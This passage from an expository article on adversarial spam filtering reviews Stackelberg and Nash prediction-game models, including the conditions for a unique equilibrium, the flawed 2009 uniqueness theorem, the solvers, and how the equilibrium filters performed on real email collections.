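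Li and Vorobeychik tested this with naive Bayes, two kinds of support vector machine and a neural network. They trained each on the Enron data, using between 5 and 1,000 words as features, and then let a simulated spammer respond. The number of words that gave the lowest error was generally higher with the attack than without it. When much of the mail was malicious, evasion could account for most of the error.

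They proposed two remedies. The simpler one replaces each group of substitutes with a single feature that records whether any word in the group is present, so swapping "money" for "cash" no longer changes the feature. This method often did significantly better than the 2011 filters on Enron email, but it did relatively poorly on Ling-Spam, where even an ordinary support vector machine had a fairly low error rate. Merging words presumably discards some useful differences between them, which outweighs the benefit when the attack does little damage.

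The other remedy is a Stackelberg game. The learner picks the weights that minimise the sum of its loss on unaltered legitimate mail, its loss on spam as the spammers would rewrite it, and a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights. The penalty tends to set weights to zero, which drops the corresponding words from the model, so the learner balances the benefit of a smaller model against the opportunities it gives spammers to evade the filter.

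Li and Vorobeychik write this as a *mixed-integer linear program*, in which some variables must be 0 or 1. These variables record which attack each spammer chooses. A full list of possible attacks would be far too long, so the algorithm builds one as it goes:

1. It groups the ideal spam messages into about 100 clusters and treats the average of each cluster as one spammer.
2. It finds the best filter against a short list of attacks.
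3. It works out how each spammer would evade that filter and adds these attacks to the list.
4. It repeats the last two steps until no new attacks appear.

An exact solver can find the best filter for the spammers and attacks on the list, but that filter may not be the best for the whole game, because clusters replace real spammers and the attack algorithm is approximate. Li and Vorobeychik describe the result as locally optimal.

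In tests on Enron email, Ling-Spam and a collection of internet advertisements, this filter had clearly lower error than an ordinary support vector machine and the linear and logistic versions of the 2011 game, at both reported spammer budgets. When spammers could send more test messages, the filter kept more words, which is consistent with the argument about dropped features. The comparison somewhat favours the new filter, because the simulated spammers used the same kind of attack it was trained against, while the 2011 filters were trained against small shifts in every feature. But swapping words is closer to what spammers do, so the 2011 filters' higher error here still counts against them.

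### An attacker who picks a distribution

Benfield and colleagues kept individual words as features in their 2024 model but made the attacker's choice continuous. The attacker chooses how often each word should appear and generates new spam at those rates, instead of editing messages. The learner trains on this spam together with the original data.

To decide whether a generated message contains a word, the model draws a random number u between 0 and 1 before the game begins. The word is present if u is above a cut-off c, so a cut-off of 0.7 puts it in about 30% of messages. An abrupt switch from absent to present has no useful derivative, so Benfield and colleagues smooth it:

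amount of the word = [ tanh(k(u − c)) + 1 ] / 2

The attacker chooses c and the steepness k for every word. If k is large, the result is almost always close to 0 or 1.

The attacker's best choice is no longer unique. If the attacker generates one message with u = 0.5 and wants the word "meeting" to be present, then k = 10 and c = 0.3 give an amount of 0.98. So do k = −10 and c = 0.7, because k and u − c both change sign and their product stays the same. The problem is also not convex. Halfway between these two choices, at k = 0 and c = 0.5, the amount is 0.5, which is worse for the attacker than either.

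Benfield and colleagues use such ties as a reason for the learner to be pessimistic. The tie in their proof is harmless, though, because both choices produce the same message and therefore the same loss for the learner. Harmful ties may exist when many messages share one distribution, but their proof doesn't include an example.

The method used in 2011 doesn't apply without convexity, so Benfield and colleagues derive equations that must hold at a locally best filter, provided that the attacker's best responses vary smoothly enough near it. One set requires that small changes to the weights don't affect the learner's loss, and another requires the same for the attacker's choices and the attacker's loss. A third set links the two losses. With 1,000 words there are 5,000 equations in 3,001 unknowns, and such a system generally has no exact solution. The *Levenberg–Marquardt method*, a standard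 algorithm for such systems, reduces the total squared error as far as it can. The error fell below the required tolerance in all the runs they report.

Solving these equations guarantees only a stationary point, where the filter may not be even locally best or the attacker's choice may not be its best response. The result depended heavily on where the search began, especially on the starting cut-offs. Starting from the word frequencies in a sample of real messages was most reliable. With good starting points, the filter often beat the 2011 filter on later email and reviews.

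### Keeping the attacker's messages plausible

The 2024 model does not penalize the attacker for changing messages. The attacker's ideal message would contain every word with a negative weight and none with a positive weight, so it would get past the filter but would not sell anything. *Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation* (Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues, 2025) limits how much the attacker can change a message. The attacker starts from real messages, which the language model BERT has turned into lists of numbers. Each altered message must keep a *cosine similarity* of at least δ with its original. This measures the angle between the two lists, and it is 1 if they point in the same direction.

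One example is a scam email telling the reader to click a link because their account has been compromised. Replacing "compromised" with "in danger" gets the email past a simple filter, and the new version has a similarity of 0.992 to the original. A string of random letters gets past more easily, with an attacker's loss of 0.443 compared with 0.869 for the "in danger" version, but its similarity is only 0.735. An unrestricted attacker would send the random letters, but a minimum similarity of 0.9 rules them out.

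The 2011 method couldn't use this limit because the permitted messages don't form a convex set. The new method again finds only stationary points, but over 100 random starting points its results varied considerably less than those of the 2024 model, so the learner needs fewer attempts to find a good filter. The loosest limit tested, 0.9, had the worst typical performance.

The limit on cosine similarity doesn't restrict the size of a message's numbers, so the attacker can multiply them all by 10 without affecting the similarity. If any permitted direction has a negative score, the attacker can keep lowering the score by scaling up the numbers, and so has no best response. The model also loses the advantage of working with individual words, since there may be no email that matches the numbers the attacker chooses.

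The ties make no difference here either. Benfield and colleagues prove that different altered messages can be equally good for the attacker, but a linear filter gives those messages the same score. Any gain over the 2011 model must therefore come from the different limit on changes or from giving the attacker only a few messages to alter, not from assuming the worst about ties.

In *Countering adversarial evasion in regression analysis*, Benfield, Vuong and Zemkoho (2025) apply the same limit to a game in which the learner predicts a number. Their example is a homeowner who, to get a higher valuation, claims to live closer to a train station than they do. Both players' losses are squared errors, as in the game of Bishop and colleagues, but a fixed limit on changes replaces the penalty. The simple formula for the attacker's response and the guarantee of a global optimum no longer hold, and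 the algorithm again looks for a stationary point.

They tested it on wine ratings and on 414 house sales, with simulated attackers who altered some of the test data to push predictions up by two standard deviations. Errors were lowest with a similarity limit of 0.95 and only one or two altered examples in training. With many more altered examples, the error rose to about that of ordinary regression.

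This model keeps the original features, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so Benfield and colleagues could see which ones the attacker changed. The attacker changed the wines' chloride content very little, and the researchers suggest that chlorides may be especially vulnerable because a small lie is enough. But in the formula from the squared-error game, the attacker changes each feature in proportion to its weight, which suggests instead that chlorides hardly affect the prediction and aren't worth lying about.

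## Simultaneous moves: the Nash prediction game and when its equilibrium is unique

The Stackelberg models assume that spammers can see the filter before they write their messages. This is unlikely in Brückner's example of an email provider that filters its own customers' outgoing mail. A customer who sends spam without allowing for the filter will probably lose the account, and so has little chance to adjust. The provider can't wait and see either, because other providers may block its server once spam gets out. Each side has to guess what the other will do, which is close to moving at the same time.

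In the *Nash prediction game*, the learner chooses the weights w and the data generator chooses the altered messages xᵢ′, neither seeing the other's move. The cost functions are the same as in the Stackelberg game, but the solution is now a Nash equilibrium. The learner's weights are a best response to the altered messages, taken as fixed, whereas a Stackelberg learner accounts for how the data generator would react to different weights.

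Brückner and Scheffer introduced the Nash prediction game in 2009 with a theorem about when it has exactly one equilibrium, but the proof was wrong. In 2012, they and the mathematician Christian Kanzow repaired the result, but only under much stricter conditions.

### What goes wrong with two equilibria

In an invented example, the only message is a legitimate newsletter, and its only feature is its style, which ranges from casual (negative) to formal (positive) and starts at 0. The learner and the sender both want it delivered, so both have the logistic loss log(1 + e^score), where the score is the learner's weight w times the style. The learner also has a penalty of 0.05w², and the sender has a penalty of 0.05 times the squared change in style.

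With a weight of 1.48, the filter treats formality as a sign of spam, and the sender's best response is a casual style of −1.48. The learner's best response to that style is a weight of 1.48, so this is an equilibrium. Reversing both signs gives a second equilibrium, in which the filter favours formal mail and the newsletter is formal. The table shows both players' costs, the learner's first, when each player aims for one of these two equilibria.

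| | Casual newsletter | Formal newsletter |
|---|---|---|
| **Filter favours casual** | 0.22, 0.22 | 2.41, 2.41 |
| **Filter favours formal** | 2.41, 2.41 | 0.22, 0.22 |

If the two players aim for different equilibria, the filter blocks a newsletter that both wanted delivered. Each then has a cost of 2.41, compared with 0.69 at the equilibrium where the filter ignores style and the sender leaves the newsletter alone. Weaker penalties raise the cost of a mismatch, which grows without limit as both penalties shrink towards zero.

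A Stackelberg learner doesn't have this problem, because the sender sees which filter it chose. When the players move at the same time, knowing that the other side will play "an equilibrium" may not be enough to choose a move. Brückner and colleagues therefore argue that playing a Nash equilibrium is rational only under four assumptions:

1. Both players move simultaneously.
2. Both know both cost functions and all the moves open to each player.
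3. Both act so as to make their own costs as low as possible.
4. The game has exactly one Nash equilibrium.

Whether the first three assumptions hold depends on the application. Assumption 2 requires a spammer to know far more than is needed to respond to a visible filter, including how much each message matters to the learner. Assumption 3 excludes a spammer who would accept a loss to harm the provider. Brückner and Scheffer warned in 2009 that the equilibrium filter may do worse than the minimax filter against such an opponent.

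Unlike the others, the fourth assumption can be checked mathematically. It depends on the losses and penalties in the model, some of which the learner chooses.

### The 2009 theorem and its flaw

The 2009 theorem required only mild conditions. Both losses had to be convex and twice differentiable in the score, both penalties had to be strictly convex, and each player's set of moves had to be convex, closed and bounded. The distinctive condition was that whenever a higher score helped one player, it had to hurt the other. This excludes the newsletter game, where both players want a low score, but it seems to fit spam very well. The theorem set no lower limit on the strength of the penalties.

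The proof studied a matrix that describes how each player's incentives change as the players change their moves. It needed this matrix M to be *positive definite*, which means that zᵀMz is positive for every vector z except zero. Brückner and Scheffer split the matrix into a sum of simpler ones and showed that none of these had a negative eigenvalue. (An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches a vector whose direction it doesn't change.)

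If two symmetric matrices have only positive eigenvalues, so does their sum, because both matrices are positive definite. This can fail for matrices that are not symmetric, and the matrices in this game generally are not, because the learner and the data generator have different cost functions. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 10) and (0, 1) and the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (10, 1) both have 1 as their only eigenvalue, but their sum has rows (2, 10) and (10, 2) and eigenvalues 12 and −8.

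A by itself isn't positive definite, even though its eigenvalues are positive, because zᵀAz = 1 − 10 + 1 = −8 for z = (1, −1). The 2009 proof therefore failed both when it added the matrices and when it inferred positive definiteness from positive eigenvalues. Kanzow noticed this in 2010, according to a 2011 preprint by Brückner and colleagues, and the published paper calls the earlier claims "unproven".

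In fact the 2009 theorem is false, so no better proof could have saved it. Suppose there is one spam message with one feature, whose value is 7. The learner has the loss log(1 + e^−score) and the penalty 0.0005w². The spammer has the loss log(1 + e^score) and the penalty ½(x′ − 7)². The losses run in opposite directions, and if w and x′ can each be anything from −100 to 100, every other condition of the theorem holds too. Setting each player's derivative to zero gives

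x′ / (1 + e^score) = 0.001w and w / (1 + e^−score) = 7 − x′

and these two equations have three solutions:

| Filter's weight w | Altered feature x′ | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1.49 | 5.51 | 8.2 |
| 6.29 | 0.76 | 4.8 |
| 11.92 | 0.03 | 0.3 |

Each player's cost is strictly convex in its own move, so all three are Nash equilibria. In the top row, the spammer hardly disguises the message, so a small weight is enough to catch it, and against a small weight a heavier disguise isn't worthwhile. In the bottom row, the spammer has removed nearly all of the telltale feature. The learner needs a large weight to catch what is left, and that large weight makes the heavy disguise worthwhile. Both players would prefer the top row, where the learner's cost is about 0.001 instead of 0.61 and the spammer's is 9.3 instead of 25.2, but neither can get there from the bottom row by changing only its own move.

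### When an equilibrium exists

The 2012 paper proves existence and uniqueness separately. Existence (Lemma 1) needs three conditions:

- Both losses are convex in the score and have continuous second derivatives.
- Both penalties are strongly convex and have continuous second derivatives.
- Each player's set of moves is non-empty, convex and *compact*, meaning that it is bounded and includes its own boundary.

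Each player's cost is then continuous and has a single minimum for any move by the other player, and a standard theorem guarantees at least one equilibrium. Without these conditions, there may be no equilibrium. One example from the squared-error game, with no penalty on the weights and no limit on their size, had none.

Real emails don't meet the third condition. A word is either present or absent, so the set of possible emails has gaps and isn't convex. Brückner and colleagues suggest also letting the data generator choose values in between. They expect this to make the filter somewhat more defensive than it should be, though less so than a worst-case filter. To keep both players' moves bounded, they nominally confine them to a ball, which can be made so large that it never affects the outcome.

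### When there is only one

The uniqueness proof uses a result from economics. In *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games*, Rosen (1965) proved that every game of a type he called strictly concave has exactly one equilibrium. Strict concavity in his sense is a condition on all the players' payoffs together. The three-equilibrium example shows that a game can have more than one equilibrium even when each player's cost is strictly convex in that player's own move.

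Rosen's *pseudo-gradient* g is a vector made by stacking the derivatives of each player's cost with respect to that player's own move, with each player's derivatives multiplied by a fixed positive number for that player. It is called "pseudo" because g is generally not the gradient of any single function. The matrix of derivatives of g is the *pseudo-Jacobian*. If this matrix is positive definite for every pair of moves, the game has at most one equilibrium.

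The argument is short. Suppose there were two equilibria, P and Q, each a pair of moves. At P, no player can reduce its cost by shifting its own move towards Q, so g(P)·(Q − P) is at least zero. Likewise, g(Q)·(P − Q) is at least zero. Adding the two gives

(g(P) − g(Q))·(P − Q) ≤ 0

But if the pseudo-Jacobian is positive definite all along the line from Q to P, the left-hand side must be greater than zero, so P and Q can't be different.

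What remains is to find out when the pseudo-Jacobian is positive definite. Brückner and colleagues split it into three matrices, as the 2009 proof had done, but they examine definiteness itself and not just the eigenvalues. The steps are easiest to follow with one message and one feature. Let L be the learner's loss and G the data generator's, with one dash for the slope and two for the curvature. The pseudo-Jacobian is then the sum of these matrices:

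| Matrix | Learner's row | Data generator's row |
|---|---|---|
| Curvature | L″x′², L″x′w | G″x′w, G″w² |
| Slopes and penalties | ρ₋₁, L′ | G′, ρ₊₁ |
| Leftover penalties | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

A penalty can curve more in some directions than in others. The slopes-and-penalties matrix includes only the smallest curvature of each penalty, and the leftover matrix contains the rest. The leftover matrix is zero for squared penalties, because they curve equally in all directions.

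For a vector z = (p, q), the curvature matrix gives

zᵀMz = (x′p + wq)(L″x′p + G″wq)

This is L″ times a square, and so never negative, when the two losses have the same curvature, but it can be negative when the curvatures differ. With x′ = w = 1, L″ = 1 and G″ = 3, the matrix, which is of the kind the 2009 proof relied on, has rows (1, 1) and (3, 3). Its eigenvalues, 0 and 4, are nonnegative, but the expression equals −1 at z = (2, −1).

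Even with equal curvatures, this matrix gives zero for z = (−w, x′), so it can't make the total positive definite without help. That has to come from the slopes-and-penalties matrix, which gives

ρ₋₁p² + (L′ + G′)pq + ρ₊₁q²

This is positive for every z other than zero if

ρ₋₁ρ₊₁ > ( (L′ + G′) / 2 )²

The penalties must therefore be strong enough to outweigh the combined slopes. Slopes of opposite sign help only to the extent that they cancel, but the 2009 theorem treated opposite signs as sufficient.

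With many messages, the proof treats the data generator as n separate senders, one for each message, which doesn't change the equilibria. This allows a different multiplier in g for each sender. The multiplier is aᵢ/bᵢ, the weight of message i in the learner's cost divided by its weight in the data generator's. The full theorem (Theorem 8) says that the equilibrium is unique if the existence conditions hold and

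- the two losses have equal curvature at every score, for either true class;
- ρ₋₁ρ₊₁ > m² · Σ aᵢbᵢ / (λ₋₁λ₊₁), where m is the largest possible size of (L′ + G′)/2, and λ₋₁ and λ₊₁ are the smallest curvatures of the two penalties before multiplying by ρ₋₁ and ρ₊₁;
- either aᵢ = bᵢ for every message, or the marginal penalty for changing one message doesn't depend on how the others change.

### What the conditions mean for spam

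Brückner and colleagues call equal curvature a crucial restriction. It is easy to choose losses that meet it, such as the logistic losses log(1 + e^−score) and log(1 + e^score), which have the same curvature at every score. The restriction is harder to justify as a description of spammers, because it requires a spammer's loss to curve at the same scores as the learner's, and at the same rate apart from the weights aᵢ and bᵢ, which nothing about sending spam suggests. The linear data generator from the Stackelberg game, who only wants low scores, has a loss with zero curvature and so does not meet the restriction against a learner with logistic loss.

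A data generator who gains exactly what the learner loses generally doesn't meet the conditions for uniqueness either, because its loss isn't convex. Brückner and Scheffer dealt with this case separately in their 2009 paper. They could not guarantee a unique equilibrium, but they showed that if the game has one, it is the minimax solution for a single joint cost, the learner's cost minus the data generator's penalty. An algorithm can look for that solution directly.

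The bound on ρ₋₁ρ₊₁ is the condition that a learner can do most about. For squared penalties, λ₋₁ is 1 and λ₊₁ is 1/n. With logistic losses m is just under 1, so the bound becomes

ρ₋₁ρ₊₁ ≥ n · Σ aᵢbᵢ

If every message has the same weight for both players, aᵢ and bᵢ are both 1/n and the right-hand side is 1. The learner then needs ρ₋₁ ≥ 1/ρ₊₁. For example, if ρ₊₁ is 8, ρ₋₁ must be at least 0.125. If the spammer's changes are penalised only a quarter as much, so that ρ₊₁ is 2, ρ₋₁ must be at least 0.5. The easier it is to disguise spam, the more strongly the learner has to penalise large weights in the filter. Brückner and colleagues find this intuitive, since a filter that fits old mail closely will do poorly if the new mail looks very different. Another reason comes from the three-equilibrium example, where ρ₋₁ρ₊₁ was only 0.001 and the weak penalty on w allowed the learner to keep up with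 a heavy disguise.

The weights can raise or lower the bound. Suppose half the messages are spam, the learner gives each legitimate message nine times the weight of each spam message, and the data generator does the reverse. The right-hand side then falls from 1 to 0.36. It rises if both players put most of their weight on the same few messages. With 400 messages, four of which carry half of each player's total weight, it is about 25.

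The bound is easier to meet when the players care about different messages because, as the newsletter game shows, an extra equilibrium requires each player to react strongly to the other over the same message. Legitimate mail is the harder case because both players want it to have a low score, so their slopes have the same sign and (L′ + G′)/2 can approach 1. For spam, the slopes have opposite signs, so half their sum always stays below ½ in size. The general bound uses the larger figure for every message. If 70% of the messages are spam and all weights are equal, the same proof works with a product of about 0.48 instead of 1.

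The squared distance always satisfies the condition on cost factors, because its penalty for changing one email depends only on that email. But spammers usually write a template and have a network of hijacked computers fill it in. Once a spammer has reworded the template, making the same change to the next thousand messages takes no extra work. If the transformation cost reflected this, the penalty for changing one message would depend on changes to the others, and the theorem would apply only if the learner and the data generator gave every message the same weight.

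All of these conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a game that breaks them may still have a single equilibrium. (Brückner at one point calls the bound on the regularisation parameters "necessary", but his theorem doesn't show that.) In the newsletter game, the bound requires ρ₋₁ρ₊₁ to be at least 1. At any equilibrium other than zero, the squared slope of the loss at the equilibrium score must equal ρ₋₁ρ₊₁. The score there is negative, so the slope is below ½, and extra equilibria appear only when the product is below 0.25. When the product is between 0.25 and 1, the game has only one equilibrium, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

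Other conditions may guarantee uniqueness too. In *Generalising Diagonal Strict Concavity Property for Uniqueness of Nash Equilibrium*, Altman, Hanawal and Sundaresan (2016) extended Rosen's condition and obtained another sufficient condition for some concave games.

### Two Nash filters

Ideally, the learner's loss would be 1 for each misclassified message and 0 for the rest, and the data generator's loss would be 1 for each blocked message. Such losses jump at the threshold, so they are neither convex nor differentiable. Brückner and colleagues replace them with smooth approximations in two versions of the game.

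*Nash logistic regression* uses the logistic loss for both players and keeps the squared penalties from the Stackelberg game. The learner's loss for a message is log(1 + e^(−yᵢ · score)), where yᵢ is the true class, and the data generator's is log(1 + e^score) for both spam and legitimate mail. The resulting filter is an ordinary linear classifier. It differs from standard logistic regression only in its weights, which the learner fits to the altered messages xᵢ′ instead of the originals.

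If the limits on the players' moves don't affect the equilibrium, the equilibrium weights are a combination of the altered messages. The slope of the logistic loss is never exactly zero, so every message contributes to the combination, even one that the filter classifies with great confidence. In a support vector machine, messages with zero hinge loss don't contribute. But the hinge loss has a kink, so it doesn't meet the requirement for a continuous second derivative.

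The *Nash support vector machine* uses a smooth substitute that Brückner and colleagues call the *trigonometric loss*. Let u be the score times the true class, so that u is positive when the filter is right, and let s be a positive number that sets the amount of smoothing. The loss is

- −u if u is below −s
- (s − u)/2 − (s/π) · cos(πu / 2s) if u is between −s and s
- 0 if u is above s

A badly misclassified message has a loss equal to its distance from the threshold, a safely classified one has none, and a piece of a cosine curve joins the two straight lines smoothly. With s = 1, a message exactly on the threshold has a loss of about 0.18. The data generator has the same loss, but treats every message as if its true class were legitimate. It therefore doesn't change a message once its score is below −s, whereas a data generator with logistic loss always changes it at least slightly.

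The two players' trigonometric losses have equal curvature, so the theorem applies. The bound is the same as for Nash logistic regression, except that ρ₋₁ρ₊₁ must be strictly greater than n · Σ aᵢbᵢ, because the slopes of the trigonometric loss can reach the values that the logistic slopes only approach.

### Finding the equilibrium

If both players repeatedly switch to their best responses to look for an equilibrium, the newsletter game can go on forever. When the filter favours casual mail and the newsletter is formal, the learner's best response is to favour formal mail and the sender's is to make the newsletter casual. If both switch at once, they are mismatched again.

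The solvers in the 2012 paper avoid such cycles in different ways. One of them measures how far a pair of moves is from equilibrium. It computes how much each player's cost would fall if that player alone switched to its best response, then adds these reductions using the same multipliers as in g. The total is zero at an equilibrium and positive everywhere else. In the mismatched newsletter game, each player could reduce its cost by about 2.2, for a total of 4.4.

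The solver repeats these steps:

1. Find each player's best response to the other's current move.
2. Move both players some fraction of the way towards their best responses. Try the full distance, then a fifth of it, then a twenty-fifth and so on, until the total possible saving has fallen by enough.
3. Stop when the moves have almost ceased to change.

In the mismatched newsletter game, going halfway would have taken both players to zero, which is an equilibrium, though not the best one. *Relaxation Methods for Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problems with Inexact Line Search* (von Heusinger and Kanzow, 2008) introduced the method for a harder class of games, in which one player's move can also limit the moves open to the others. The method is sure to work here because, under the conditions of the uniqueness theorem, moving towards the best responses always reduces the total saving at first.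 It usually needs only a few rounds, but each round requires solving several optimisation problems, with more for every step size it tries.

The other solver, *extragradient descent*, needs only derivatives. If each player took a small step downhill on its own cost function, they could circle the equilibrium or spiral away from it. Suppose one player controls u and tries to make the product u·v small, while the other controls v and tries to make it large. The equilibrium is at u = 0, v = 0. Starting from u = 1, v = 0 with a step size of 0.5, these plain gradient steps lead to u = 1, v = 0.5, which increases the distance from the equilibrium from 1 to about 1.12.

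Extragradient descent treats that point as a trial. It calculates the derivatives there, then returns to the starting point and uses them to take the real step. This gives u = 0.75, v = 0.5, at a distance of 0.90. The trial step lets each player anticipate the other's move. In the prediction game, the solver also chooses its step sizes as it runs and moves any point outside the permitted set to the nearest point inside. Under the conditions of the uniqueness theorem, it converges to the equilibrium. Each round is quick, but the solver often needs several thousand, and neither solver was clearly faster overall.

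### Testing the bound

Brückner and colleagues tested whether the bound on ρ₋₁ρ₊₁ matters in practice. They drew 400 emails at random from mail that an email provider had collected between 2007 and 2010, and weighted them equally, which made the bound ρ₋₁ρ₊₁ ≥ 1. They ran extragradient descent from a random starting point until it converged. Then they ran the other solver on the same emails from a different random start and measured the distance between the two sets of filter weights after each round. They did this ten times for each setting, and plotted the results for Nash logistic regression with values of ρ₊₁ from 1 to 64.

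When the product was 1 or 2, the solvers always reached the same filter, to within numerical accuracy. This equilibrium filter always differed from the one that ordinary logistic regression found. The solvers still agreed every time when the product was ½ or ¼, even though these values violate the bound by factors of 2 and 4. When the product was smaller still, some runs failed to converge or began to move toward different equilibria.

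It isn't clear how much smaller. According to the text, these failures occurred when the bound was broken by a factor of 8 or 16, but the figure's legend gives the two lowest settings as 2⁻⁴ and 2⁻⁶ times 1/ρ₊₁, which would be factors of 16 and 64. The 2011 preprint and Brückner's thesis contain the same mismatch. If the legend is right, nobody tested factors between 4 and 16.

Agreement between two solvers also doesn't prove that the equilibrium is unique, because, as Brückner and colleagues say, a second one may exist but be hard to find. A failed run doesn't prove that there are several either, because the solvers are no longer guaranteed to converge when the conditions fail. Still, the results suggest that the theorem's conditions are stricter than necessary by a factor of about 4 on this mail. The factor is exactly 4 in the newsletter game, but that game has one message instead of 400,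 so the match may be a coincidence.

The margin matters because the researchers did not always stay within the bound. In a later experiment on how much senders change their mail, they fixed ρ₋₁ at 1/n, which is 0.0025 for the 400 training messages, and varied ρ₊₁ from 1 to roughly 100. These settings violate the bound by a factor of 400 when ρ₊₁ is 1 and by a factor of 4 when it is 100. For most of that range, the altered messages may belong to one of several equilibria.

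## How the equilibrium filters performed on real email

Brückner and Scheffer tried out the Stackelberg filters on real email in 2011, and Brückner and colleagues did the same with the Nash filters in 2012. Both studies used the same four collections of dated messages:

| Collection | Messages | Period | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | 169,612 | June 2007 – April 2010 | Mail from an email service provider |
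| Mailing lists | 128,117 | April 1999 – May 2006 | Public mailing lists, plus spam from a spam trap |
| Private | 108,178 | August 2005 – March 2010 | The researchers' own mail, newsletters and spam |
| TREC 2007 | 75,496 | April – July 2007 | A public collection for testing spam filters |

The researchers drew 20 training samples from each collection, each with 200 spam and 200 legitimate messages chosen at random from the oldest few thousand, and trained every method on each sample. The filters then classified later mail without retraining. In the provider's collection, this later mail covered almost three years.

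### Counting wins

Their score was the *F-measure*, which combines the share of blocked messages that are spam with the share of spam that the filter blocks:

F = 2 × spam caught / (2 × spam caught + false positives + missed spam)

A perfect filter has an F-measure of 1. A false positive counts as much as a missed spam, whereas Androutsopoulos and colleagues had counted it up to 999 times as much. A provider therefore can't judge from these scores whether a filter is safe for important mail. F-measure can also be high for a filter that blocks too much when most of the mail is spam. By Cao and colleagues' count, about two thirds of the TREC 2007 messages are spam, so a filter that blocked everything would score 0.80.

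To compare two methods, the researchers split the later mail in each collection into 20 consecutive blocks and ran a paired t-test on each block. The test checks whether one method's 20 filters beat the other's by more than chance would explain. A difference significant at the 5% level counted as a win. The four collections gave 80 comparisons for each pair of methods. The table shows the game filters' wins and losses against the two ordinary methods.

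| Game filter | Against logistic regression | Against support vector machine |
|---|---|---|
| Stackelberg, logistic loss (2011) | 57–5 | 69–6 |
| Stackelberg, linear loss (2011) | 48–6 | 54–6 |
| Stackelberg, worst-case loss (2011) | 29–0 | 50–8 |
| Nash logistic regression (2011) | 72–0 | 72–0 |
| Nash logistic regression (2012) | 59–5 | 57–8 |
| Nash support vector machine (2012) | 71–2 | 65–2 |

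Every game filter won far more often than it lost, but the counts don't show how large the wins were. The 80 comparisons are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the same 20 filters are tested on every block in a collection, and a filter that handles one month's spam well will probably handle the next month's well too. The results come from only four collections, two of which overlap by almost three years.

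The order of moves made little difference. Brückner and Scheffer's best Stackelberg filter, which used logistic loss, beat Nash logistic regression in 16 comparisons and lost in 14, with no significant difference in the other 50. The Nash filter had the better record against the ordinary methods.

The data generator's aims seem to have mattered more. The Stackelberg filter with worst-case loss lost 57–2 to the Nash filter and 48–9 to the Stackelberg filter with logistic loss. This fits the argument that spammers are not simply trying to maximise a filter's errors. But worst-case training isn't always a handicap, since an older worst-case method, the support vector machine for invariances, lost to the linear Stackelberg filter by only 23–20. In 2012, Brückner and colleagues used a version of that method in which the attacker could delete up to 25 words from each spam, and it lost 57–5 to Nash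 logistic regression.

The ordinary filters ranked differently in the two studies. In 2011, logistic regression beat the support vector machine 44–6. In 2012, on the same collections, it lost 40–2. The researchers don't discuss this reversal, but they had changed how they tuned the filters. In 2011 they chose settings by cross-validation within the 400 training messages, and in 2012 they used slightly newer held-out mail. If tuning can reverse this ranking, one should be careful about small differences between the game filters. The game filters beat both ordinary methods under either tuning procedure.

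### The price of caution

Brückner and colleagues also simulated an attack. They gave the learner one sample of 400 old messages and the data generator another. The data generator computed its equilibrium changes and applied them to its own sample. They then tested the filters on that sample with and without the changes, and repeated the whole procedure 100 times. The table gives the average F-measures of ordinary logistic regression and Nash logistic regression.

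| Collection | Ordinary, no attack | Nash, no attack | Ordinary, attack | Nash, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | 0.957 | 0.924 | 0.912 | 0.925 |
| Mailing lists | 0.987 | 0.984 | 0.958 | 0.976 |
| Private | 0.961 | 0.944 | 0.903 | 0.912 |
| TREC 2007 | 0.980 | 0.979 | 0.955 | 0.961 |

On the provider's mail, the ordinary filter's score of 0.957 corresponds to about 9 errors for every 100 spams caught. The attack raises this to about 19. The Nash filter makes about 16 with or without the attack, so it loses more accuracy on unaltered mail than it gains on altered mail.

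Suppose the provider faced this attack on some days and unaltered mail on the rest. The Nash filter scores 0.033 lower than the ordinary filter on days without an attack and 0.013 higher on days with one, so its average is better only if attacks come on more than about 70% of days. On the mailing lists, it scores only 0.003 lower without an attack and 0.018 higher with one, so attacks on about one day in seven are enough. On the provider's mail, the Nash support vector machine needs fewer attacks than the Nash filter to come out ahead, because it scores 0.939 in both cases, while the ordinary version drops from 0.955 to 0.928.

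The attacker in this test plays the same game that the learner solved. This match with the learner's assumptions, much like the one in the 2004 experiments, favours the Nash filter. But the attack on ordinary logistic regression is probably weaker than it could be, because the data generator responds to an equilibrium filter, whereas a spammer who could see the ordinary filter's weights would target those.

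### Which messages changed

In the provider's collection, the data generator facing Nash logistic regression added 22.5 words to the average spam and removed 31.2. It added 0.7 words to the average legitimate message and removed 1.0. In the other three collections, it added between 8.6 and 24.3 words to each spam and removed about 11, and it again barely changed legitimate mail. The model lets a word be present to any degree, and these figures add up the partial changes, so 22.5 added words might be 45 words that are each half present.

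The results for the Stackelberg game were similar. With ρ₊₁ at 4, senders added 14.6 words to each spam, removed 17.6, and made about three changes to each legitimate message. With ρ₊₁ at 1,024, they added and removed fewer than two words per spam in total.

The small changes to legitimate mail are realistic, but the changes to spam are harder to judge. The researchers had years of later spam and could have checked whether spammers added and dropped the words the game predicted, but neither study reports this check.

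### Where the advantage shrinks

On TREC 2007 the methods performed about equally, though some of the game filters did slightly better. The collection covers only three months, and the researchers believe that its early and late messages come from nearly the same distribution, so a filter would gain little from preparing for changes.

The advantage also shrinks as the training sample grows. Brückner and colleagues trained filters on between 50 and 3,200 of the provider's messages and concluded that the game filters help most with small and medium samples. That makes them less useful to a large provider, which has plenty of examples. The tests also measured how well filters work months or years after training, which matters less to a provider that can retrain daily.

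The game filters also take longer to train. The solver that moves both players towards their best responses took up to 150 times as long as the ordinary method, and extragradient descent was slower than the ordinary methods. The linear Stackelberg filter trained fastest of the game filters. Once trained, all these filters are ordinary linear classifiers, so classifying a message takes no longer than usual.

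### A spammer's costs that nobody could measure

The learner has to choose a value for ρ₊₁, the weight on the data generator's changes. Brückner and colleagues hoped to estimate it from old mail. They trained filters on samples from the 2,000 oldest messages and tested different settings on samples from the next 2,000, because they expected spammers to have changed their mail a little in between.

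This worked for the learner's own parameter, ρ₋₁, for which held-out mail gave a value close to the best one for later mail. It did not work for ρ₊₁, which clearly affected scores on later mail but had almost no effect on held-out scores. The researchers concluded that ρ₊₁ is difficult to estimate without labelled future messages or some other knowledge of the spammers. They set ρ₊₁ to 8 for Nash logistic regression and 2 for the Nash support vector machine in all four collections, because these values did well on held-out mail across many settings of ρ₋₁.

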